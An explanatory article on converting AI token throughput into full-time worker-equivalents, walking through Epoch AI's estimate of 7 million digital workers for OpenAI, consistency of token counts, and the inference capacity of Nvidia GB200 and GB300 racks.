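# How many AI agents could the world's computing power run? Converting tokens into full-time workers

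## What an agent count measures and how it is calculated

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips, and the supply of chips limits how much work the models can do. Several researchers and commentators have tried to express that limit as the number of full-time human workers whose output would match that of the world's AI chips, or of one company's. Their estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about a thousand to tens of millions. Even similar estimates may measure different things. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated about 7 million workers for OpenAI alone, and five months later 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated 6.8 million for the whole world.

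### Tokens, chips and hours

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word page is about 1,000 tokens. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computation it takes grows with the number of tokens. For each token, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (parameters are the numbers set during training). *Counting AGIs*, a November 2024 essay on how many human-level AIs their first developer could run, and Epoch AI's estimate both use this rule of thumb. Each operation is a FLOP, and chip makers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these active parameters count. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

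Chips differ in speed, so estimators convert them to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* expresses a company's whole fleet as the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

An agent is a model working on a long task. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes agents as systems that plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight. The model works in a loop. It writes tokens that include an instruction to a tool, such as a command to run a program or open a file. Software runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes more tokens, repeating the process until it finishes or abandons the task.

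At each turn of the loop, the model needs the whole history of the task, which keeps growing. The servers keep intermediate results from earlier turns in memory so that they don't have to process all of it again. Tokens whose results are reused are called cached tokens. They take far less computation than fresh input, but they do take up memory. An agent's traffic consists of fresh input, cached input and output, which includes reasoning that the user may never see. Most of this traffic is cached input. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, cached tokens made up more than 85% of agents' tokens, according to the October 2026 Tom's Hardware article *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

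The comparison measures human work in full-time equivalents, a unit personnel departments use to add up staff who work different hours. Two half-time employees, for example, make one full-time equivalent. Here, one full-time equivalent means eight hours of work a day, five days a week.

### The formula

Every count of this kind comes down to one division:

worker-equivalents = tokens available per day for agent work ÷ tokens per worker-day

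A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one full-time human on tasks the AI can do, and tokens per worker-day is the number of tokens an AI uses to do what a person does in eight hours. In symbols,

$$W = \frac{T}{d}$$

The numerator $T$ is rarely public, so estimators often build it up from hardware:

$$T = \frac{N \times F \times u \times a \times 86{,}400}{c}$$

$N$ is the number of chips and $F$ is each chip's theoretical maximum FLOP/s. Utilisation, $u$, is the share of that maximum that goes into useful tokens. Allocation, $a$, is the share of the computing power that goes to agents rather than to training, chat or anything else. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, and $c$ is the FLOP per token.

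Suppose a small data centre has 1,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. If utilisation is 10% and half the capacity goes to agents, the chips perform about $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ useful operations a day for agents. At 200 billion FLOP per token, that produces roughly 20 billion tokens. If a worker-day takes 1 million tokens, the data centre supplies about 20,000 worker-equivalents. These inputs are invented, but the same calculation applies to real ones. Because the terms multiply, getting any one of them wrong by a factor of three changes the answer by the same factor.

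Published calculations do not always show every term. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made an early one for GPT-4, which *Counting AGIs* retraces. He assumed that training GPT-4 used $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP over 115 days, or $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, and asked how many copies of the model the same chips could run. At an assumed $10^{12}$ FLOP per token, they could process 3 million tokens a second. He set a human's pace at 10 tokens a second and got 300,000 copies. The calculation has no term for utilisation because Davidson started with the operations the chips had performed rather than their theoretical speed. It also has no term for allocation, since he used the entire training cluster to run copies. He compared rates per second, so each copy works around the clock and covers three eight-hour shifts. The 300,000 copies would therefore complete 900,000 worker-days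 every day.

The hardware version of $T$ is also a simplification. When an agent with a long history writes its output, the chips often wait for data from memory, so arithmetic speed matters less than it does in the formula. Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. An estimator who works only in FLOP/s has to adjust $u$ to account for the difference, and a value of $u$ from last year's chips may be quite wrong for this year's.

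### Agents, worker-equivalents, jobs and dollars

An agent count can measure running processes, amounts of work, jobs or money, and the answers can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical firm employs analysts for 40 hours a week at $50 an hour. They spend a third of their time drafting reports, which an agent can do just as well and ten times as fast, and the rest meeting clients, which the agent cannot do at all.

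An agent count measures how many agents are running, even if some are slow or stuck. Li and Bye (2026) count this way in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, defining an agent as one continuously running session of a model. They then convert sessions into full-time workers by hours alone. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times a 40-hour work week, so 1.9 billion sessions of an efficient model become 8 billion full-time workers. Li and Bye acknowledge that this leaves out speed and quality. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives speed as a separate figure, forecasting that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed at the end of 2027, so quoting only the number of copies omits a factor of 50.

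The firm's agent counts as ten worker-equivalents for drafting, because in a 40-hour week it does as much drafting as a person would in 400 hours. If it also ran at night and on weekends, it would count as 42, provided there were enough reports to draft. It counts as zero for client meetings, so crediting it with 3.3 analysts (ten multiplied by a third) would not describe the work it does.

The number of jobs the agent replaces depends on the firm and its customers, not on the supply of tokens. Its 400 hours cover the weekly drafting of 30 analysts, but it does not do any analyst's whole job. The firm could give the remaining 800 hours of meetings to 20 analysts and let ten go, or it could keep all 30 and see more clients, so the agent could replace anywhere from zero to ten jobs. Real jobs are harder to divide up than this one. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026)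 gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would mark a colleague's. The best models averaged 65%. A follow-up in November 2026, reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, covered six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard that the group expects of an employee. Epoch AI likewise warns that its figure of 7 million does not mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people, because the models cannot do everything those people do.

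Dividing AI spending by salaries gives yet another count. The agent's drafting would have cost the firm $20,000 a week in wages, but the tokens are much cheaper. In an example from Epoch AI, debugging that takes a software engineer an hour costs $50 to $100 in pay and $1 to $10 in tokens from GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. If drafting that would take a person an hour costs $5 in tokens, the firm spends $2,000 a week, the same as one analyst's pay. Dividing spending by salaries therefore gives one worker, rather than the ten found by dividing tokens by tokens.

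The master formula calculates only the worker-equivalent. The 6.8 million in 01.me's estimate is a count of running agents, because the post defines a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second, regardless of what those tokens achieve. It gets the figure by dividing the output speed of the world's chips by that rate.

### Counting the same tokens above and below the line

The division is valid only if $T$ and $d$ cover the same kinds of token. Suppliers and users report tokens in different ways, so an estimator who takes one figure from each can easily end up with figures that cover different kinds.

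A worker-day of agent work in the data centre with 1,000 chips might consist of 0.25 million output tokens, 0.75 million fresh input tokens and 9 million cached tokens. Of these 10 million tokens, 90% are cached, which is similar to the pattern on OpenRouter. The earlier calculation used 1 million tokens per worker-day because it counted only the output and fresh input, which the model has to process in full. If all the agents work like this, the data centre handles 5 billion output tokens a day and 200 billion tokens in total.

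| Tokens supplied per day | Divided by output tokens per worker-day (0.25 million) | Divided by all tokens per worker-day (10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Output only (5 billion) | 20,000 | 500 |
| All kinds (200 billion) | 800,000 | 20,000 |

Either way of counting gives 20,000 worker-equivalents if used consistently. Mixing the two gives an answer 40 times too large or 40 times too small. These two wrong answers differ by a factor of 1,600, even though both use the same assumptions about the chips and the work.

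Published throughput figures differ in whether they count input tokens. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes a speed test for AI hardware under agent workloads, reports total throughput as input plus output tokens, including cached input. Dividing that total by a worker-day of output alone would seriously overstate the number of agents. 01.me counts only output in both the throughput and the worker-day, and assumes that input takes almost no computing because servers can cache most of it. Its division is sound, though input may take more computing than it assumes.

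A numerator calculated from FLOP matches neither row of the table. Dividing computing power by the FLOP per token gives the number of tokens that the model processes in full, which is output plus fresh input. The denominator must count the same tokens, so the right one is the worker-day of 1 million tokens. Dividing by output tokens alone would give 80,000 workers for the data centre instead of 20,000.

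The throughput figure and the agents' workload have to match in their proportions of input and output tokens, as well as in the kinds of tokens they count. A model can process many input tokens at once but writes its output one token at a time, so an output token generally occupies the hardware for longer than an input token. A throughput figure from a test with long documents and short answers will therefore overstate what the same chips can do for agents that write a lot.

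### A definition task by task

The most careful definition of a digital worker is in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation by AI might change the world economy. It starts from a question: how many humans would it take to do the same amount of a given task as an AI system with a given amount of computing power? For each task $i$ that AI can do, the number of digital workers is

$$N_i = \frac{C_i}{R_i}$$

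where $C_i$ is the runtime compute (computing power for inference) that goes to the task and $R_i$ is the runtime compute that the task requires per worker. This is the master formula again, with compute in place of tokens. If both halves of $W = T/d$ are multiplied by the FLOP per token, the top becomes the compute available and the bottom becomes the compute that one worker's output takes. GATE measures both in "effective" FLOP, which also give credit for better algorithms. The real change is the subscript, since each task now has its own requirement.

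GATE lines up all the tasks in the economy from the simplest, at $i = 0$, to the most complex, at $i = 1$, and sets

$$R_i = \max\left(1, \frac{f^{-1}(i)}{C_T}\right)^m \times 10^{\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 i}$$

The second factor is the least compute on which the task can run, and it grows exponentially with the task's complexity. If $\gamma_1$ were 2, the most complex task would need 100 times the compute of the simplest, so chips that could supply 1,000 digital workers for the simplest task would supply ten for the most complex. The first factor accounts for the extra compute needed when a model is too weak for the task. $C_T$ is the size of the largest training run so far, and $f^{-1}(i)$ is the training that would let a model do task $i$ with the minimum compute. A model with less training than that can make up some of the gap by using more compute each time it does the task, at a rate that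 $m$ sets. If the gap is too large, no amount of runtime compute is enough, and the number of digital workers on that task is zero.

A single total doesn't show how much the number of workers varies by task. In the example with $\gamma_1 = 2$, the same hardware is equivalent to 1,000 workers or to ten, depending only on the task. Workers on one task also can't replace workers on another. GATE treats tasks as complements in production, so adding more labour to the automated tasks raises output less and less while the other tasks still require people.

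In practice, requirements probably vary less smoothly than in GATE, which ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, even though translation is not simple work. 01.me estimates that an agent produces 10 to 100 times as much code or written analysis as a person without AI, but no more than a person when it has to click through ordinary desktop software. According to the post, agents using such software took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the task required. By these estimates, the post's 6.8 million digital employees could do the work of 68 million to 680 million people when writing code and documents, but of at most 6.8 million when filling in forms.

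## A complete estimate: how Epoch AI reached seven million digital workers

The estimate of 7 million comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), which Epoch AI published on 3 October 2025. Denain and colleagues were interested in how AI could affect economic growth. If a shortage of labour limits growth, and AI can fully replace human workers, then the economy could grow much faster, because companies can add chips faster than the human population can grow. OpenAI's spending on computing power, for example, rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. The paper estimates how large a workforce OpenAI's existing chips could supply, based on the chips it had in 2025 and on GPT-5. OpenAI has since released newer models.

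Epoch AI divided the number of tokens OpenAI could produce in a day by the number of tokens per worker-day. Neither number was public, so Epoch AI estimated each in two ways.

### Tokens per day, from chips and from messages

Epoch AI started by estimating OpenAI's total computing power from reports in The Information, a technology news site. It arrived at 1.1 million H100-equivalents and thought the true value was 90% likely to be between 800,000 and 1.4 million. About 44% of the total, or around 480,000 H100-equivalents, went to inference, which means running models. The rest went to training and experiments.

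An H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 480,000 of them could in theory perform $8.3 \times 10^{25}$ a day. Epoch AI assumed that utilisation was between 5% and 30%, drawing partly on its own estimates for two openly available models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. That gives between $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ useful FLOP a day. The post uses a round $10^{25}$, equivalent to a utilisation of 12%. (Epoch AI's full calculation also allows for newer chips that can work with 4-bit numbers, which is faster.)

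OpenAI has not disclosed how large GPT-5 is. Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, and so needs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing $10^{25}$ FLOP a day by those two figures gives 100 trillion and about 17 trillion tokens a day. The post gives the range as 10 to 100 trillion.

The second estimate starts from customer usage. People sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. Another three months of growth at that rate gives about 4 billion a day in September. Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, which gives 16 trillion tokens a day. It then added 25% for the API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day.

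The least certain number here is probably the 4,000 tokens, for which the post gives no source. That is about 3,000 words, much longer than an ordinary chat reply, so it presumably includes hidden reasoning or text that the model reads. If the true average were 2,000, this estimate of the supply would halve.

On 6 October, three days after Epoch AI's post appeared, OpenAI (2025) announced that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day, compared with the 4 trillion Epoch AI had assumed. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* that the company's figure for 2023 was 200 million a minute, so traffic had grown 30-fold in two years. Replacing 4 trillion with 8.6 trillion would raise the usage estimate from 20 trillion to about 25 trillion tokens a day. However, OpenAI did not specify whether its figure included input. If it did, much of the 8.6 trillion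 could be input rather than text the models generated.

Epoch AI combined the hardware and usage estimates in a mixture, a probability distribution that takes some of its values from one estimate and the rest from the other. The median was 19 trillion tokens a day. A mixture's median has to lie between the medians of its two parts, so this is slightly lower than the rounded figures suggest. As a check, Epoch AI compared it with the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models reportedly processed in July 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 35 trillion a day, though over 31 days it comes to 32 trillion. Google's figure is reasonably close to the estimate, but its count may include input tokens, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

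### Tokens per worker-day, from thinking and from tasks

Epoch AI based its estimate on how fast people think, estimated at 380 words a minute, because the words a person speaks or writes in a day leave out most of their thinking. Over eight hours, that comes to 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers.

This calculation treats a GPT-5 token as worth the same as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Epoch AI also looked at how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks from METR, which tests AI models on tasks and records how long people take to do them. On a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and dividing 19 trillion tokens by those figures gives a range of 2.4 million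 to 24 million workers.

Comparing the two denominators shows that GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 tokens on these tasks for every token of human thought, if people do think at 380 words a minute. The ratio would be lower for translation, where GPT-5 needs few tokens. Epoch AI kept both methods because it did not want to rely too heavily on software tasks or on a one-to-one exchange rate.

Multiplying by eight also assumes that a day's work takes the same number of tokens as eight separate one-hour tasks. A long project could take more, since the agent has to keep track of what it has done, or fewer if it can reuse what it learned in the first hour.

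The two numbers in the division may also count different kinds of token. The hardware estimate covers every token that GPT-5 processes in full, including fresh input. But when Epoch AI calculated the cost of the METR tasks, it priced every token at GPT-5's output rate, which suggests that it counted only output tokens. If so, the hardware estimate would be four times too high for an agent that reads three fresh tokens for each one it writes, and its range would fall to between 2.5 and 25 trillion output tokens a day.

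### How the ranges become 7 million

The number of workers depends on which supply estimate goes with which worker-day. This table recalculates it from the figures in the post.

| Tokens supplied per day | 240,000 per worker-day (thinking speed) | 800,000 per worker-day (tasks, low) | 8 million per worker-day (tasks, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 42 million | 12.5 million | 1.25 million |
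| 19 trillion | 79 million | 24 million | 2.4 million |
| 100 trillion | 417 million | 125 million | 12.5 million |

Epoch AI's median was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of the interval is easy to reproduce, because at 240,000 tokens per worker-day, 300 million workers need 72 trillion tokens a day, well within the hardware range. The bottom is lower than anything in the table. Getting 400,000 workers from 10 trillion tokens a day would take 25 million tokens per worker-day, three times the highest figure in the post. Epoch AI's calculation must therefore allow for values outside the quoted ranges, which is reasonable if those ranges are only the likely values.

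The median of 7 million workers is harder to explain. With a supply of 19 trillion tokens per day, each worker would use 2.7 million. That is close to the geometric mean of the task-based range, 2.5 million, which would give 7.5 million workers. Thinking speed gives 80 million workers. If the two methods had equal weight, the median should be near 25 million, the geometric mean of their results. The post does not give the weights, but the median is almost the same as the estimate from METR's software tasks alone, so thinking speed seems to have affected mainly the top of the interval.

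The post's comparison with an older method also contains a number that doesn't fit. The older method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, it performs $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in 24 hours, so $10^{25}$ FLOP a day would be enough for about 116,000 brains. The post rounds this to 100,000 and calls it around 500 times smaller than Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million. But 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000, or 70 times the rounded figure.

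The gap would be 500-fold only if Epoch AI's estimate were about 50 million. Denain and colleagues also summarised the post as finding that OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions of digital workers", which fits 50 million but not 7 million. The most likely explanation is that an earlier version had a higher median, and the summary and the factor of 500 stayed in when the median changed.

Part of the 60-fold gap comes from comparing different working hours. The brains run all day and night, while Epoch AI's digital workers work eight hours. In eight hours a brain would perform $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so the same chips could match about 350,000 brains working a normal day, which narrows the gap to 20-fold. The estimate of 7 million workers is therefore right only if GPT-5 can do a day's work with a twentieth of the arithmetic that a brain supposedly does in a working day. Epoch AI regards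 both methods as highly uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many FLOP/s a brain performs.

### What the 7 million leaves out

The count covers only tasks that AI could already do in 2025. Epoch AI expects the count to become more meaningful as AI learns to do more of what people do. It would then be a lower bound on AI's economic effect, since AI would also do things no person can.

Epoch AI also ignored speed. An output of 19 trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second, the rate in 01.me's definition, OpenAI could run 2.2 million agents at once. Each would write 8.6 million tokens in 24 hours, enough for about three worker-days at 2.7 million tokens each, which again makes 7 million workers. At half the speed, OpenAI could run 4.4 million agents, which would do the same total work. The faster agents would be more useful for a job with a deadline,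 but a count of worker-days doesn't include speed.

Epoch AI also didn't set any capacity aside for OpenAI's existing customers. The usage estimate consists entirely of tokens that people were already using, many of them for chat. To put 7 million digital workers on new tasks, OpenAI would have needed to take chips away from ChatGPT or have a lot of spare capacity. The 7 million figure is best read as the amount of work that all of OpenAI's inference chips could do if they did nothing else.

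The calculation accounts for memory only through utilisation, though Epoch AI noted that a more sophisticated estimate would model memory bandwidth (how fast chips can read data from memory) directly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes a later estimate, based on memory shipped through 2027, that 33 million to 171 million agents could run at once on frontier models.

### The same method applied to AI researchers

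Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer (2.1 million). It is still tiny next to the world's working population, and Epoch AI concluded that so few workers could not cause explosive growth even if AI could do every job. But if all seven million did AI research, they would far outnumber the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000, including people who don't do research.

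*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) applied the method to this case. Its authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and years of progress take months or less. One step in their argument is to estimate how many researchers the AI systems would amount to.

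They took OpenAI's supply as roughly $10^{13}$ tokens a day. For the denominator they used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The division is

$$\frac{10^{13} \text{ tokens per day}}{5 \times 10^{5} \text{ tokens per researcher-day}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

or 20 million researchers. Allowing the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times lower or higher gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. In their main text, Chan and colleagues use the bottom of this range, writing that one company's computing power could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers".

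The range is narrower than Epoch AI's because it varies only the number of tokens a researcher needs per day and leaves out uncertainty about the supply. RE-Bench came out in November 2024, before GPT-5, so its token counts come from older models. With Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5, $10^{13}$ tokens a day would be enough for 1.25 million to 12.5 million researchers, rather than 20 million. A more basic problem is that 500,000 tokens is what the models wrote during a run, whether or not the result was as good as an expert's day of work.

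Chan and colleagues deal with this by making the estimate conditional. It applies once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts, and only if they need about as much computing power as today's. The second condition could easily fail, since a system might reach expert level by using a larger model or reasoning for longer. If a researcher-day took ten times as much computing power, the central estimate would fall to 2 million and the range would start at 200,000, so "at least millions" would no longer hold. At 100 times as much, the range would start at 20,000. That is still more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ, so the conclusion that AI researchers would outnumber human ones is much safer than the estimate of how many there would be.

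The cost of running them might also fall quickly. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If researchers became cheaper to run at those rates, the same chips could run 100 times as many in eight months to two years. But part of the past decline came from better hardware, so software improvements alone would probably take longer to achieve this.

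A workforce 100 times larger would not do research 100 times faster. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may duplicate each other's work, and that some research is hard to divide among many people. Experiments also need chips, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Adding researchers does not directly shorten a run that has already started.

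## How many tokens the world's AI chips can produce

Denain and colleagues estimated OpenAI's supply from the theoretical speed of its chips and an assumed utilisation. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* made a more detailed estimate for all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips worldwide, based on how long chips take to do the arithmetic and to fetch data from memory. It estimated that these chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. The range is wide because output depends on how much the model has to read, which is a lot for agents.

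### Reading, writing and waiting for memory

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input at once and stores intermediate results in the key-value (KV) cache. In the second, called decode, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step, the chips must read both the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory again.

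Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A GB200 rack, which holds 72 connected chips, can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. Even if the rack read only the 32 billion active parameters, reading them would take about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. A rack serving one user at a time would therefore spend nearly all its time reading from memory.

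Servers get around this by batching, which means writing the next token for many users at once. The rack reads the parameters once for everyone in the batch, so 100 users share the same 0.87 milliseconds. Each extra user adds only some arithmetic and another KV cache to read, so total output rises with the number of users until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that point, adding users makes everyone wait longer without raising total output.

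Prefill hardly needs batching, since the thousands of tokens in a single input already share one pass through the parameters. Its limit is arithmetic.

### The calculation for one rack

Epoch AI's basic case is a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It chose these numbers partly because hardware tests often use them and partly because requests on OpenRouter average about 6,000 tokens in and 800 out. OpenRouter's traffic is a small sample. a16z's *State of AI* put it at just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when Google was processing about 43 trillion a day.

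For each stage, Epoch AI takes the longer of two times:

$$t = \max(t_{\text{compute}},\ t_{\text{bandwidth}})$$

The first is the time for the arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data to and from memory. Using the longer time instead of their sum is reasonable because chips can do both at once, for example by loading one layer of the model while computing another.

The arithmetic for prefill has two parts. One is the usual two operations per active parameter. The other is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to those before it. For $B$ users with $L$ input tokens each,

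$$t_{\text{compute}} = B \times L \times \left(\frac{2P}{F_4} + \frac{A}{F_8}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of active parameters, $A$ is the number of attention operations per token, and $F_4$ and $F_8$ are the rack's speeds for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. $A$ is itself proportional to the length of the text, so doubling the input quadruples the total work for attention. With 8,000 input tokens, prefill takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user. Moving the data takes 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch, plus a negligible amount per user.

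Decode takes 1,000 steps, one for each output token. Reading the parameters 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds, however many users there are, and reading the KV caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic always takes less time than the reading. Kimi K2.6 stores its KV cache in compressed form, which makes it quicker to read but roughly triples or quadruples the arithmetic for attention during decode.

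Since prefill leaves the memory connection mostly idle and decode leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle, servers can overlap the two. In chunked prefill, the chips process pieces of the next inputs while they write the current answers. The time for a whole batch is then the larger of the total arithmetic and the total data movement. In milliseconds,

$$t_{\text{cycle}} = \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)$$

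The two terms are equal at about 870 users. The table shows what the formula gives for batches of different sizes.

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 435 | 920 | 400,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 |

Cutting the batch from 870 users to 100 makes the service about 40% faster for each user but reduces the rack's total output by five-sixths, which is why fast responses are expensive to provide. Doubling the batch to 1,740 users halves each user's speed and leaves total output unchanged.

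The exact crossover is uncertain because Epoch AI gives the arithmetic time for decode as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in another. The formula uses 0.5; with 0.3, the crossover would be nearer 1,090 users. The crossover also depends heavily on input length, dropping to 130 users with 25,000 input tokens.

Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct guess saves the large model a step, which would have required a full read of its parameters. At a fixed batch size, this can triple decode speed. The whole request runs 1.6 to 2 times as fast, because prefill takes as long as before. Once arithmetic is the limit, speculative decoding does not raise total output, so it mainly lets a rack reach its maximum output with fewer users, each of whom gets faster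 service.

### Checking the theory against real hardware

With all of this included, Epoch AI's article gives two figures for the theoretical output of a GB200 rack, 610,000 and 640,000 tokens a second. Real systems are slower because chips have to exchange data and software isn't perfectly efficient. Epoch AI estimated how much slower from 111 test runs in InferenceX, a collection of hardware tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6.

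Epoch AI added three adjustable numbers to its calculation and chose the values that best predicted how long users in the tests waited for the first token and for each later one. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their theoretical memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The calculated output per GB200 rack fell to 400,000 tokens a second, close to 65% of the theoretical figure, as expected if arithmetic is the main limit for short requests. The 5-millisecond delay also limits each user to 200 tokens a second without speculative decoding, so the individual speeds in the table are far too high for real systems.

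The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because even the largest Kimi test used far fewer chips than a full rack. Before the adjustments, the theory overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average, though it was more accurate at high throughput.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, which together contain 3.4 million chips. The table below shows Epoch AI's results for all these racks. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

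| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second | Output tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 1,700 trillion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 520 trillion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 43 trillion |

At 100 tokens a second each, the 6.8 million digital employees in 01.me's estimate would generate 680 million tokens a second, slightly more than the lowest of these results.

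### Why long inputs cut output fortyfold

Output falls by a factor of 40 between the first and last rows, mostly because there is more text to read. A request in the last row contains 129,000 tokens rather than 9,000, about 14 times as many, but still produces only 1,000 tokens of output. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from attention, which increases the computation needed for each token as the text gets longer. This reduces the figure in the third column from 180 billion tokens a second to 65 billion.

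An agent late in a long task may well have 128,000 tokens of history, but the estimate of 500 million tokens a second is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange in which the model reads the entire input from scratch, but agents mostly reuse cached input.

At the opposite extreme, the whole history is already in the cache, so there is no prefill and memory becomes the limit. The KV cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and the rack has to read it again at every step. A rough estimate from Epoch AI's figures is that a rack running at 30% of theoretical bandwidth could serve about 800 such users at 35 tokens a second each, the minimum speed Epoch AI considers acceptable. All 48,000 racks together would write about 1.3 billion tokens a second, and speculative decoding would raise this further. Real agents fall between the two extremes,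 so for long tasks a supply of 1 billion or more tokens a second seems more likely than 500 million.

The detailed calculation also supports the simpler one that Denain and colleagues used, which assumed 5% to 30% utilisation. At two operations per active parameter, the totals in the third column use about 27% of the chips' theoretical 4-bit speed for short requests and 10% for the longest, both within that range. Utilisation therefore depends on the work as well as the hardware, and an estimate of the number of agents should use a value from the lower part of the range.

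These results are for Kimi K2.6, which was weaker than the best models of May 2026. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot charges roughly what Kimi costs to run, which would make GPT-5.5 almost four times as expensive to serve. If the extra cost is all chip time, the same racks could produce about 5 billion tokens a second with GPT-5.5 for short requests, and about 130 million for the longest ones.

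### How many tokens the world processes

Google publishes the largest token count of any company. In May 2026, Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) put its traffic at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. That is 1.2 billion a second, the figure Epoch AI uses. Google describes these tokens as "processed", which very likely means it counts both input and output.

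The number of tokens that Google's models write is therefore much smaller, but nobody outside the company knows the ratio of input to output tokens. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for each output token, which gives 130 million output tokens a second. Thompson (2026), who compiles the token figures that AI companies disclose, assumes three, which gives about 300 million. Either figure is around 1% of the 20 billion that the Nvidia racks could write with short requests. Google also makes its own AI chips, so this percentage only compares the sizes of the figures.

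Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide from Exponential View, a technology newsletter. That is about 5 billion a second, again counting all tokens processed. The estimate looks plausible because China and Google together account for more than half of it. Thompson lists 140 trillion tokens a day for China in March 2026, or 1.6 billion a second, and Google adds 1.2 billion a second.

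Epoch AI concludes that the Nvidia racks could handle all of this traffic with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium inputs. The qualification seems to come from comparing the traffic's 5 billion tokens, which include input, with the 500 million output tokens the racks could produce. If each request had 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, only 39 million of the 5 billion would be output, and the racks could produce almost 13 times that. They would have enough capacity in all three cases, and would fall short only if output made up a much larger share of the traffic than long inputs imply.

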